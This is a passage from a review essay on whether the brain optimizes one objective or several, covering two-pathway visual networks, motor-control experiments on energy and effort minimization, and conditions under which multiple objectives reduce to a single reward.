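Bakhtiari and colleagues compared the networks with recordings from five visual areas in mice shown 30-second films. They classed three areas as more ventral and two as more dorsal. A trained network with a single pathway resembled the ventral areas better than any comparison model did, but it matched the most dorsal area no better than an untrained network did.

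They then built a network that split into two identical pathways after the first layer and rejoined at the end. Each pathway was half as wide as the original, and both learned from the same loss. One came to resemble the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas, although nobody had assigned them these roles. The ventral-like pathway was better at categorizing pictures, and the dorsal-like pathway was better at judging the direction of moving dots. Even when only 20% of the dots moved together, the dorsal-like pathway picked the right direction out of four almost 40% of the time.

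Bakhtiari and colleagues attribute this to competition between shape and motion. A network has to ignore movement to recognize a dog whether it is running or sitting, but it has to ignore shape to recognize running in both dogs and cats. Both abilities help to predict the next moment of a video, but in a single pathway they compete for the same units, and shape seems to prevail because it reduces the loss more. A second pathway provides units that can learn to represent motion. The network with two pathways predicted about as well as the original, with 285,000 adjustable parameters instead of 435,000.

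Specialization in Bakhtiari's network depended on both the loss and the wiring. When the same two-pathway network learned to name the actions in the videos, both pathways became ventral-like. In *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2021) likewise found that dividing a network into modules doesn't generally make the modules specialize unless the division is extreme.

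This is good evidence that different areas can arise without different objectives, but weaker evidence that mouse areas arise this way. The second pathway clearly improved the match with only one of the two dorsal areas, since the network with one pathway had matched the other area about equally well. The two streams are also less distinct in mice than in primates. Bakhtiari and colleagues tried only two tasks with labels, naming objects and naming actions. They accept that a combination of tasks closer to a mouse's life might also produce both streams.

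### Streams from short connections

Bakhtiari and colleagues had to build in the two pathways. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, describe a network that can develop its own map. They place the units of each layer on a simulated sheet of cortex and train the network to reduce

L = L(task) + 0.25 × (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + …)

The first term trains the network to respond similarly to altered versions of one photograph and differently to other photographs. Each S is a spatial loss for one layer, which is lower when nearby units respond more alike than distant ones. It stands in for a penalty on long connections, since neurons that need to communicate often respond to similar things.

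In primates, neighbouring neurons in the first visual area prefer lines at similar angles. Margalit and colleagues scored the smoothness of this map at 0.68 in macaques, 0.64 to 0.83 in their networks, and only 0.28 to 0.39 in networks without the spatial penalty. A later layer formed patches for categories such as faces and places, similar in number and size to those in people. But the spatial penalty reduced the network's accuracy at recognizing objects from 48.5% to 43.9%. It also left only 20 to 31% of units sharply tuned to one angle, compared with 45% in macaques. And the researchers chose the penalty's weight, 0.25, by checking which value best matched the brain, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting.

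In *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues apply this kind of network to human brain scans. They distinguish a lateral stream, which other researchers associate with motion and social information, from the dorsal and ventral streams. They report that networks trained for the behaviour each stream is supposed to serve captured its responses and organization poorly, while a network with one self-supervised task and a spatial penalty predicted the responses, the separation into streams and the differences between them. In an early version of this work, *Topographic DCNNs Trained on a Single Self-Supervised Task*, Finzi et al. (2022) found the best match when the network learned without labels and the spatial penalty had an appropriate weight.

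This result challenges Scholte and colleagues more directly, because it tests the two explanations against each other. But a network trained for a stream's behaviour can fail because the wrong behaviour was chosen for training. A person uses the dorsal stream to catch a ball or step over a kerb, and a task based on photographs may capture little of this. The "single" objective in Finzi's title is also a sum of two terms, although all the network's units learn from the same sum, so no stream has an objective of its own. If genes make neighbouring neurons connect to each other, a brain could get the effect of the spatial term from its anatomy, without learning to reduce it.

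*Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares families of networks with hours of recordings of people's brains and behaviour, and identifies two main computations, recognizing objects and recognizing motion regardless of what is moving. Both emerge in networks that learn how the world changes over time. But in this account the two computations are spread continuously across the cortex instead of falling into separate streams. This largely contradicts the separation that Finzi's network is meant to explain. A continuous spread fits some of the findings reviewed in *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (Han and Sereno, 2024), such as that some neurons in the dorsal stream respond to shape and some in the ventral stream respond to position. Both the 2025 paper and Finzi's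 are preprints and have not yet been peer reviewed.

### Areas for faces and places

The human ventral stream has areas that respond most to faces, places, bodies or written words. One argument for giving faces their own objective comes from an experiment by Dobs and colleagues, which *A tale of two lexica* summarizes. They trained two networks of the same design, one to categorize faces and the other to categorize objects. Each did worse at the other's task than the network trained for it. This suggests that a brain benefits from separate features for faces and objects. But it could acquire both sets from one objective, just as Bakhtiari's network learned about both shape and motion.

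*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) describes a network trained with one objective, which was to respond similarly to different versions of the same photograph. The objective included no categories, and the network had no special wiring for any category. Some of its units still came to respond selectively to faces, and others to bodies, scenes or words. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (2026) tests such units in ways that researchers have tested the face and place areas of people. The units reproduced most of the effects, including preferences related to curvature and to an object's real size, but only partly reproduced the face area's sensitivity to the shapes of faces and the place area's sensitivity to spatial layout.

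These networks need pictures with faces in them, but not an objective for faces. People took those pictures and usually pointed the camera at something interesting. A baby has to direct its own gaze, and an early preference for face-like patterns could determine what it sees. An innate drive might therefore shape the face area by selecting its input, while the area learns by the same rule as its neighbours.

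### Evidence for separate tasks

Several recent studies still favour separate tasks. In *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026) used about 150,000 images of some 450 objects to train networks both to recognize objects and to predict where a hand should grip them. A network whose later layers split into two pathways learned the grasping task faster than an equally large network with one pathway, and it recognized objects as well as a network trained only on recognition. On new categories of object, only the two-pathway network still grasped better than a network trained on grasping alone. The tasks also interfered with each other less in its later layers. These results suggest a good reason for evolution to separate the streams, though the study measured how well the networks performed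 and didn't compare them with brains.

In *From Tasks to Topology* (2025), one network learned to classify objects and predict grasps, and it developed two functionally distinct pathways without any built-in division. *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation* compares a two-branch network with the brains of people watching a film. The branch that learned where to look matched the dorsal stream, and the branch that learned what was there matched the ventral stream. These results support Scholte's theory as a possible explanation of the streams, but they don't rule out Finzi's, because a network can develop two streams in more than one way.

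The dorsal stream offers the best chance of telling the theories apart, because networks trained on photographs can learn little about movement. According to *STSBench*, Mineault, who also worked on Bakhtiari's study, compared simple motion filters with two networks, one trained to name actions and the other to estimate its own movement through a scene. He and his colleagues concluded that the dorsal stream is optimized for estimating one's own movement.

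An experiment could test whether the dorsal areas learn to predict the next image or to estimate the mouse's own movement, using signals from its legs as the correct answer. One mouse could run through a virtual corridor while a second mouse, held still, watched the same images. If the dorsal areas learn only by predicting the next image, they should develop similarly in both mice. If they learn by estimating movement, they should develop poorly in the mouse held still. The experimenter would have to keep both mice equally alert, since a bored mouse might learn less whatever its objective.

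### What a match leaves open

We may learn little about the objective from even a very good match between a network and a brain area. Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 networks with human visual cortex in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*. Networks with very different designs and objectives predicted brain activity almost equally well when other factors were the same. The choice of training images made the largest difference. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) had already reported that many different networks predict high-level ventral areas well. So when two networks differ in both their objective and their training images, a better match for one is weak evidence for its objective.

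The usual measures may also miss real differences. Suppose one neuron responds to faces and another to places, so a face produces the activity (1, 0) and a place produces (0, 1). In a second pair of neurons, a face produces (0.7, 0.7) and a place produces (−0.7, 0.7), where a negative number means less activity than usual. Both standard methods treat the pairs as equivalent, because the distance between the two responses is about 1.4 in each pair and a weighted sum can convert one pair into the other. But a neuron that receives input only from the second neuron of a pair could distinguish faces from places in the first pair but not in the second, where that input is 0.7 for both.

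Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, devised a measure that can distinguish such cases. It breaks responses down into a few components, such as one for faces and one for food, and checks whether the brain and the network assign the same pictures to the same component. Ordinary networks matched the ventral, dorsal and lateral streams well on the standard measures, but on the new one they matched the ventral stream clearly and the other two much less. This weakens claims that one network explains all the streams, at least until the networks behind those claims pass the same test. The streams may still share an objective, because the networks were trained only on still photographs and might have matched the other streams better if trained on videos.

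Research on navigation faces the same difficulty. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire whenever an animal reaches one of many places that form a hexagonal grid. Some networks that learn to track their position develop similar units, which seemed to suggest that tracking position is the objective behind grid cells. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) varied the design and settings of such networks and found that the grids might depend more on the modellers' particular choices than on the objective.

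In *ReGraph*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained several networks to recognize actions in videos. Only the version in which the dorsal stream influenced the ventral stream developed both grid-like patterns and codes that carried over to new contexts. Without that influence, accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 72.3%. Both versions had the same final task, so the wiring determined whether the two features appeared together.

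A match between a network and a brain area also can't show how the area came to respond as it does. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch to predict the brain activity of people looking at pictures, with a separate network for each of four areas, including a face area and a word area. Such a network could match its area extremely well, even though the area itself doesn't develop by learning to predict brain scans.

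Different losses can have the same minimum. If a connection's strength, w, settles at 3, it might have reduced (w − 3)² or |w − 3|, and we can't tell which from the final value. We can distinguish them only while the connection is changing. With a fixed learning rate, gradient descent takes smaller and smaller steps on the first loss as w approaches 3, but steps of constant size on the second. Comparisons between fully trained networks and adult brains miss this evidence.

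Separate streams and face areas are therefore weak evidence for separate objectives, since networks can develop something like them with one objective or with several. Evolution can make two areas different in at least three ways, by giving them different teaching signals, inputs or wiring. In Bakhtiari's network, adding a second pathway was enough, provided the network had the right loss. If researchers found a signal that reached only the dorsal stream and showed that altering it changed what that stream learned, they would have much stronger evidence for a separate objective there. Greenstreet and colleagues have evidence of this kind for the tail of the striatum, and it would still hold if the whole visual cortex had a single objective.

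## Do movements reveal a cost that the brain minimizes?

Movement offers the best behavioural test of whether animals act as if they were minimizing something, because researchers can measure and change several of its costs. They can record how far a hand lands from its target, how much energy a walker uses and how hard each muscle works. They can also make quick steps more tiring, for example, and see whether people then walk differently. By contrast, nobody can directly measure the loss that an area of visual cortex might be reducing.

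*Embodied sensorimotor control* points out that a person could reach for a cup of coffee along infinitely many paths, yet people reach in very similar ways. Theorists who believe the brain optimizes explain this similarity by proposing that people choose the path with the lowest cost.

### Correcting only what matters

According to Todorov (2004), earlier theories concentrated on the best path to plan in advance and ignored feedback from the senses. In 2002 he and Michael Jordan had proposed optimal feedback control instead. In this theory, the brain keeps estimating the state of the body and uses a rule to turn each estimate into commands to the muscles. The best rule is the one that minimizes a cost such as

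J = error² + w × effort²

added up over the whole movement, where w determines how much effort counts.

Since corrections take effort, people should correct only deviations that threaten the task. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* compares this to steering a boat, where a gust of wind calls for a stronger correction in a narrow channel than on the open sea. The theory therefore predicts that people's movements will vary most where variation doesn't interfere with the task.

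Suppose someone controls a cursor with both hands, and the cursor always appears midway between them. If the left hand drifts 1 cm to the left and the right hand drifts 1 cm to the right, the cursor stays where it is and neither hand should correct. If something pushes the left hand 2 cm to the left, the cursor moves 1 cm. The left hand could bring it back alone by moving 2 cm, or each hand could move 1 cm. If effort is the squared distance each hand moves, the total is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the hands should share the work. They should also leave part of the error uncorrected. If the cost J is the squared cursor error plus w times the total effort, and w is 0.1, moving each hand 1 cm gives a J of 0.2, but moving each 0.83 cm gives 0.17.

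*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* tests this prediction. Ten people used both hands to move either one shared cursor or two separate cursors, one with each hand. On half the trials, a robot pushed a randomly chosen hand sideways. With two cursors, only the hand that was pushed needed to correct. People's hands responded differently in the two tasks, as the theory predicts. The model's weights came from movements without any push, so the experimenter couldn't adjust them to fit the corrections.

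This is good evidence that people correct errors according to the task, but it doesn't prove that the brain minimizes a cost. A simple rule that each hand corrects half of any cursor error would produce much the same behaviour without calculating effort, and mathematicians have shown that many feedback rules are optimal for some cost.

### How bad is a large error?

The formula above squares the error, so an error twice as large counts four times as much. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested whether people weigh errors this way. They controlled how lopsided the errors were and measured how this changed people's average performance.

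Where people aim reveals how they weigh large errors against small ones. Suppose four out of five of a person's throws land 1 cm to the left of where she aims, and the fifth lands 4 cm to the right. If she aims at the target, her squared errors over five throws add up to 20. If she aims 1 cm to its right, they add up to 25, because four throws hit the target but the fifth misses by 5 cm. She should therefore aim at the target if she wants to minimize squared error. But the distances by which she misses add up to 8 cm when she aims at the target and 5 cm when she aims to its right, so she should aim to the right if she wants to minimize distance.

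Körding and Wolpert found that the cost rose roughly with the square of the error for small errors, but much less steeply for large ones. *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* likewise describes squared error as a good approximation that penalizes large errors too much. People seem to give rare large misses less weight than squared error does, which makes sense if they are often accidents.

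The result applies to a task in which people tried to be accurate and could learn from the size of their errors. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* distinguishes this from learning through success and failure, and notes a proposal that the two use different neural mechanisms. If the thrower found out only whether she had hit the target, she should aim 1 cm to the right, because she would then hit it four times out of five. The same person might therefore minimize different loss functions depending on the feedback she gets.

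### Changing the cheapest way to walk

At any given speed, people tend to take steps at the rate that uses the least energy. Evolution or years of practice could have produced this habit, so it doesn't show that people minimize energy as they walk. *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) tested whether they do by changing which step rate used the least energy. People walked in a robotic exoskeleton, a pair of motorized leg braces that resisted the bending of their knees. When the resistance increased with step rate, a slower rate than usual used the least energy, and when it decreased with step rate, a faster one did. The rate that used the least energy was never the one with the least resistance, so the researchers could tell whether people were saving energy or just avoiding the force on their legs.

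The participants walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second, taking about 108 steps a minute. For the first 12 minutes with the resistance on, they didn't change their step rate, although a small change would have saved energy. They then spent 15 minutes trying out faster and slower steps, sometimes in time with a metronome. Afterwards, people who met more resistance at high step rates lowered their rate by 5.7% on average, which reduced the energy they used by 8.1%. People who met more resistance at low rates raised their rate by 6.9% on average, which reduced the energy they used by 4.0%. When a metronome moved participants away from their new rate and then stopped, they returned to it within seconds, even if this increased the resistance.

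This is much stronger evidence than a match between habits and costs, because the researchers changed the cost in two directions and people adjusted their movements accordingly each time. Selinger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every other objective, but another objective would have to produce changes in the same directions and of about the same size.

The experiment gives less support to the word "continuously" in the paper's title. The known sensors of energy use react too slowly to explain how people returned to the new rate within seconds, so Selinger and colleagues conclude that people had learned to predict that rate. When the researchers switched the resistance off, people stayed near the new rate for minutes, although their old rate once again used the least energy. They seem to have searched for a good rate when prompted and then reused the one they found.

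*Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (McAllister, Chen and Selinger, 2025) reviews later experiments, which have produced mixed results. Abram, Selinger and Donelan (2019) found that people adapt the width of their steps in the same way. In another experiment, researchers linked treadmill speed to the difference between left and right steps so that uneven steps saved energy, and people began to walk unevenly. The evidence was less clear when people walked over ground, and when researchers applied forces at the waist to change the energy needed for walking more drastically. *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization* (Wong, Selinger and Donelan, 2019) reports that people on a treadmill usually need to experience the new energy demands before they adapt. Those whose steps naturally vary more are more likely to adapt without help.

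People don't always choose the movement that uses the least energy. Cyclists in one experiment preferred to pedal at about twice the most economical rate, though this used only about 5% more energy. In another experiment, people preferred walking uphill to walking in a crouch, even though walking uphill used more energy. It also put less strain on individual muscles. The brain might be trying to limit muscle fatigue, or it might estimate energy use from muscle activity and get it wrong in unusual situations.

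One experiment tested whether the brain senses energy use through the sensors that monitor gases in the blood. Researchers changed the oxygen and carbon dioxide that people breathed in according to their step rate, so that these sensors would signal that an unusual rate used the least energy. People breathed harder and felt more exertion at their usual rate, but they kept to it. Either the brain doesn't use these sensors to choose a step rate, or other signals outweighed them. The energy that walking actually required hadn't changed, so people who kept to their usual rate were still walking efficiently.

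### Inferring a mixture of costs

Selinger and colleagues began with one cost and tested whether people minimized it. With inverse optimal control, researchers start from the movements and work out which cost would make those movements optimal. They list some plausible costs, give each a weight, and calculate the movement that minimizes the weighted sum. They then adjust the weights until the calculated movement matches the real one as closely as possible.

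Suppose a person can touch a vertical bar at any height, and touching it at height h has an energy cost of (h − 10)² and a smoothness cost of (h − 20)². Energy alone favours 10 and smoothness alone favours 20. If she minimizes a weighted sum of the two costs and touches the bar at 14, the weights must be 0.6 for energy and 0.4 for smoothness, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. But touching it at 14 isn't evidence that she minimizes anything, because every height between 10 and 20 fits some pair of weights. To test the weighted sum, the researcher has to keep the weights and change the situation. If she starts from a position where energy favours 0 and smoothness favours 30, she should touch the bar at 12.

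Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, asked twenty people to reach for a real bar. Many costs predict nearly the same path to a single point, but their predictions differ more for a bar. The participants looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it wherever they liked. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting positions, which gave 2,000 movements. The height at which they touched the bar varied about three times as much as the distance by which they missed it, as optimal feedback control would predict. But each person kept to a fairly narrow part of the bar.

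The researchers considered eight costs from earlier theories, including mechanical energy, the smoothness of the hand's path, the smoothness of the joints' rotation and the size of the commands to the muscles. For each person, they looked for one set of weights that fitted the movements from all five starting positions. On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%, and this mixture clearly described 15 of the 20 people. Neither cost was enough alone. From two of the starting positions, joint smoothness predicted a hand path that curved the wrong way, while energy predicted one that curved the right way but too much.

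A mixture of eight costs can always fit at least as well as any one of them, because the other seven weights can be zero. Berret and colleagues therefore also tested a simpler mixture of energy and joint smoothness, with the same weights for everyone. This mixture matched the paths better overall than any single cost, but smoothness alone better predicted where people touched the bar, with an error of about 5 cm compared with 8 cm for the mixture. This is a weak test because the researchers chose the weights using the same movements, but they report that the mixture also accurately predicted reaches to single points.

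A bigger limitation is that inverse optimal control assumes the movements are optimal for something. It would return a best-fitting set of weights even if someone were only repeating an old habit. Berret and colleagues found that many heights on the bar had nearly the same cost, and they suggest that people may aim to keep the cost below some threshold rather than find the minimum. In that case, the weights would describe which movements people find acceptable, even if no part of the brain adds up energy and smoothness.

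### Habitual muscle patterns

De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, tested whether people find a better way to use their muscles when the old way stops being efficient. They recorded electrical activity from muscles that move the wrist, and a computer calculated from it the force the muscles would produce. People used this simulated force to reach targets on a screen. The researchers could therefore paralyse a muscle in the simulation without affecting the real one. *Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?* describes the first experiment, in which six men reached for 16 targets in different directions.

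Suppose two muscles pull in the same direction and a target requires a force of 10. If effort is the sum of the squared forces, it is lowest, at 50, when each muscle supplies 5. If the simulation ignores the first muscle, the second has to supply 10. Effort is then lowest, at 100, if the person relaxes the first muscle. If she keeps using both equally, the effort is 200, and half of it is wasted.

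De Rugy and colleagues found that people increased the activity of all their muscles instead of using only the helpful ones. People also kept using a muscle when the simulation made its force unusually erratic. The same habits persisted when the researchers actually weakened a muscle by damaging it. When the simulation used a different forearm position from the real one, people tended to use the muscle pattern suited to the real position. De Rugy and colleagues conclude that the brain probably recalls a pattern that is good enough instead of calculating an optimal one.

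Gerald Loeb, who co-wrote the paper, has developed this idea further. In *Optimal isn't good enough* (2012), he observes that optimization attracts engineers because it picks one solution from many possible ones. In *Learning to Use Muscles* (2021), he proposes that people learn movements by trial and error, starting in infancy, then recall and combine them to suit new situations. Infants make millions of such attempts before they move well. *How might humans learn to use muscles?* suggests that calculating the best solution may never be practical for a body as complex as ours. According to *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination*, Loeb also argues that a cost makes sense in a nervous system only if it is based on something the person can feel.

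Learning what is good enough still requires some measure of success, so Loeb's theory doesn't remove objectives. It differs from optimization in where learning stops. Two people with similar bodies could keep different habits, even if one wasted more effort. Selinger's walkers changed their steps to save as little as 4%, which is evidence against a very loose standard of "good enough". Cyclists who ignore a saving of about 5% fit Loeb's theory better, though over longer rides they pedal closer to the most economical rate.

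### Can the theory survive any result?

A defender of optimization can reply that de Rugy's participants hadn't had enough time to learn. This is plausible, because Selinger's walkers also kept to their old habit until they had tried something else. Researchers could test this explanation by showing people their muscle activity on a screen, guiding them through the lower-effort pattern many times, and then letting them reach for the targets as they liked. If people still went back to the old pattern, slow learning would be a much less convincing explanation.

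Another possibility is that the brain minimizes effort but can't control each muscle separately. *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation* examined people who produced forces with their arms. Minimizing the effort of synergies, groups of muscles that the brain activates together, predicted muscle activity better than minimizing the effort of individual muscles. This could explain why people keep using a muscle that doesn't help. But if habit creates the groups, as Loeb thinks, the two theories are hard to tell apart except by retraining people, which should change a habit but not a fixed group.

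Defenders can also say that the researchers left out a cost. *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* assumed an extra cost for changing a planned movement, because people who had to place a cursor as close as possible to a target seemed to care about something besides accuracy. That is reasonable, since replanning may take effort. But a theorist could explain de Rugy's results just as easily by adding a cost for departing from a habit, and then every habit would be optimal by definition. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure the extra cost in one task and use the same value to predict behaviour in another.

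Wolpert, Diedrichsen and Flanagan (2011), in *Principles of sensorimotor learning*, define a system as optimal if it minimizes some cost function under given constraints. This rules nothing out if a theorist chooses the cost and the constraints after seeing the behaviour, as with the learning curves that Hennig and colleagues studied. Berret and colleagues concede that a theory in which the brain may combine different objectives for each task could be unfalsifiable. Even a theory with a single cost can be compatible with too many results. McAllister and colleagues note that some studies find people walk at the speed that minimizes the total energy used per metre, while others find that they minimize only the energy used beyond what the body needs at rest. These speeds differ, and measurements of energy are imprecise, so researchers could call a wide range of speeds optimal. Loeb's theory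 has the same weakness, because any movement that succeeds can count as good enough unless he specifies in advance how much waste people will tolerate.

McAllister and colleagues review a study that avoids the problem. The researchers measured how much energy people used when they walked in circles of different sizes at different speeds. They then calculated how to walk other paths, such as around obstacles and through doorways, using the least energy. People slowed down for turns and avoided sharp corners, as the calculations predicted, and sometimes took a longer path because it required less energy.

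## Do several objectives add up to one?

Berret and colleagues described people's reaching movements as a compromise between energy and smoothness, with a fixed weight for each. If a theorist could weight and add up all the brain's objectives this way, the total would itself be an objective. People who believe in one objective and people who believe in many would then be describing the same brain. Only some sets of objectives can be combined this way.

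### Weighted sums

Scalarization means combining several objectives into one number, most simply with a weighted sum. In Vamplew and colleagues' argument about food and safety, no weighted sum could select the compromise. Whether a weighted sum can select a compromise depends on the shape of the available trade-offs.

Suppose a rat can feed anywhere on a path from an open field to its burrow, and that the food f and safety s at each spot satisfy f² + s² = 100. The field has 10 for food and 0 for safety, the burrow has the reverse, and the middle of the path has about 7.1 for each. If the rat maximizes a weighted sum of food and safety, with weights of one half, the middle scores about 7.1 and the ends score 5, so the rat feeds in the middle. If food counts for a third more than safety, the best spot has 8 for food and 6 for safety. Every spot on the path is best for some pair of weights,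 because the points form a curve that bulges outward on a graph.

On another path, the trade-offs satisfy √f + √s = √10. The ends are the same as before, but the middle offers only 2.5 each of food and safety, so the curve bends inward. One of the ends therefore has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. As the rat got hungrier, it would stay at the burrow until food had more weight than safety, then run all the way to the field. On the first path, it would have moved gradually. Someone who saw only the sudden switch might conclude that one objective had replaced another, although the rat was maximizing a weighted sum throughout.

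A rat that spent half its time at each end would average 5 on each score, which is better than the middle. The inward bend therefore matters only if the rat can't divide its time, or if averages are misleading, as they are when one meeting with a cat is fatal. Even then, maximizing a different single number, such as the lower of the two scores, would lead to the middle.

### When preferences fit a single reward

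Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of a single reward. This is a claim about goals, whereas "Reward is enough", which he co-wrote, is about how intelligence arises. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and show that a single reward can express these preferences only if they meet five conditions:

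- The animal can compare any two prospects, even if it finds them equally good.
- Its preferences never go round in a circle.
- If it prefers nuts to seeds, it prefers a chance of nuts to the same chance of seeds, as long as the alternative outcome is the same in both gambles.
- If it prefers nuts to seeds and seeds to nothing, some gamble between nuts and nothing is exactly as good as seeds.
- Putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that experience.

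If preferences meet the first four conditions, we can give every history a number so that the animal always prefers the prospect with the higher average. The reward for an event is then the amount by which it changes this number, but we may need the animal's whole past to calculate it. The fifth condition lets us calculate the reward from the latest experience alone. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly concludes that adding up rewards is enough only if preferences meet an extra condition. Otherwise the agent may need a second signal that multiplies rewards.

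A rat that likes variety breaks the fifth condition, because it prefers seeds after nuts and nuts after seeds. A single reward can still express this preference if we count the rat's last meal as part of its present situation, so the rat isn't a serious problem for the reward hypothesis.

A brain with several objectives could break the other conditions, depending on how it settles conflicts between them. Hayden and Niv point out that someone choosing between two apartments might compare them one feature at a time and pick the one that is better on most features. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C for price, B, C, A for size and C, A, B for location. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two features to one. The same cycle could arise if three brain regions each ranked the places to go and the majority ranking determined the choice, even if each region's own ranking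 were consistent.

If each region could veto a move, the brain would break the first condition. Suppose one region blocks any loss of food and another blocks any loss of safety. A rat in a place with 3 for food and 5 for safety won't move to a place with 5 for food and 3 for safety, and it won't move back if it starts there. If we improve the second place to 6 for food and 4 for safety, the rat still won't leave the first, because it would lose safety. A rat that liked the two original places equally would now move, so this rat doesn't like them equally. The forum post *Selection processes for subagents* makes a similar point about financial markets, where people trade only if nobody loses. No series of trades can leave such a market worse off, yet in general no single utility function describes its behavior. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that a reward function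 can't express a goal that involves incomparable outcomes.

Fixed limits break the third condition. Suppose a rat wants as much food as possible but won't accept more than a 1% chance of meeting a cat. It prefers a place with 2 grams of food and a 1% risk to one with 6 grams and a 2% risk. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that both places will be closed and the rat will stay home, with no food and no risk. Choosing the first place now gives the rat an average of 1 gram and a 0.5% risk, and choosing the second gives it an average of 3 grams and a 1% risk. Both choices are within the limit, so the rat now prefers the second, although the places haven't changed. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that maximizing one reward within limits on another can break both the third and fourth conditions.

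These examples show that a brain can lack a single reward without being irrational or badly designed. A limit on danger might be a very good rule. But we can't infer several objectives from an animal's inconsistent choices alone. As Bowling and colleagues point out, having a goal is different from pursuing it well, and an animal with one goal might make mistakes. Repeating the choices after the animal has had plenty of practice would help separate the two explanations, since practice should reduce inconsistencies caused by mistakes but not those caused by a veto.

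### When regions work against each other

Two regions that learn at the same time may not combine their losses at all. Suppose region A changes x to lower xy, while region B changes y to lower −xy. Each region follows the slope of its own loss. With a step size of 0.1, A subtracts 0.1 × y from x, and B adds 0.1 × x to y. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 and update simultaneously, this is what happens:

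| Step | x | y | A's loss | B's loss | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.198 | −0.198 | 1.010 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.299 | 0.290 | −0.290 | 1.015 |
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.396 | 0.372 | −0.372 | 1.020 |

A's loss rises at first, because B's changes raise it by more than A's changes lower it. It later falls, then rises again. The two regions are in a game in the mathematical sense, because each one's loss depends on what the other does. The state circles (0, 0) about once every 63 steps, and it is 37% farther out after the first circle. The two losses always add up to 0, so the total loss would give us no reason to expect the brain to change.

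The state drifts outward because each update moves it in a straight line, slightly off the circle. With a step size of 0.01, it moves out by only about 3% per circle. In continuous time, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so x² + y² changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0. The state therefore stays on the circle and returns to where it began.

This closed loop can't be descent on any single function of x and y. The function would have to fall as the state moved, yet be back at its starting value when the state returned to its starting point. The step-by-step version is less decisive, because the distance from the centre grows at every step, so someone could claim that the regions are maximizing that distance. But as the steps shrink, the growth disappears and the state still circles.

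If A's loss is instead x² + xy and B's is y² + xy, the losses differ, but both regions lower the same function, P = x² + xy + y², which mathematicians call a potential. Changing x alters A's loss and P by the same amount, and changing y does the same for B's loss and P. From (1, 0), again with a step of 0.1, the state moves to (0.8, −0.1), then to (0.65, −0.16), and eventually settles at (0, 0). Over the first two steps, P falls from 1 to 0.57 to 0.34.

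The sum of the losses, (x + y)², differs from the potential. At (1, −1) the sum is already at its minimum of 0, but both regions would keep changing until they reached (0, 0). A theorist who added up the local objectives could therefore miss the single objective behind them.

We can also tell the two cases apart without waiting for a full circle. In the first case, raising y pushes x down, but raising x pushes y up. In the second, raising either one pushes the other down. If two regions follow the slopes of a shared potential, their effects on each other must have the same sign, and must be equal if the regions learn at the same speed. An experimenter could test two brain regions by altering one, measuring how learning changes in the other, and then doing the reverse. Effects of opposite sign would count against a shared potential.

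The first case can arise even if the regions' purposes don't conflict. One circuit might learn to predict what the rat will find, while another learns to seek out whatever the first predicts badly. The same prediction error would then be a loss for the first circuit and a reward for the second. Evolution could favour this arrangement because it makes the rat explore, and in that sense both circuits would serve one end, but their learning still wouldn't have to lower a single function.

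### Objectives that depend on the animal's state

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, suggests that looking for one ultimate objective may be a mistake, because people are so good at creating new ones. He describes an agent that works on two levels. On the lower level, it pursues a goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. On the upper level, it chooses that goal using what he calls a subjective function, which depends on the agent's own state.

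The subjective function he studies is expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the reward prediction errors that the agent can expect while pursuing a goal. As long as the agent's estimates change slowly, most of the terms cancel, leaving

U = V − V̂

where V is how much reward the agent would really get and V̂ is how much it currently estimates. Suppose a rat knows that a familiar spout is worth 0.9, so V and V̂ are equal and U is 0. A high ledge that it can't reach is worth 0, and the rat knows that too, so U is again 0. A new box is worth 0.6, but the rat's estimate is 0.2, so U is 0.4 and the rat should choose the box. Once it has learned what the box is worth, U falls to 0 and it should look for something else.

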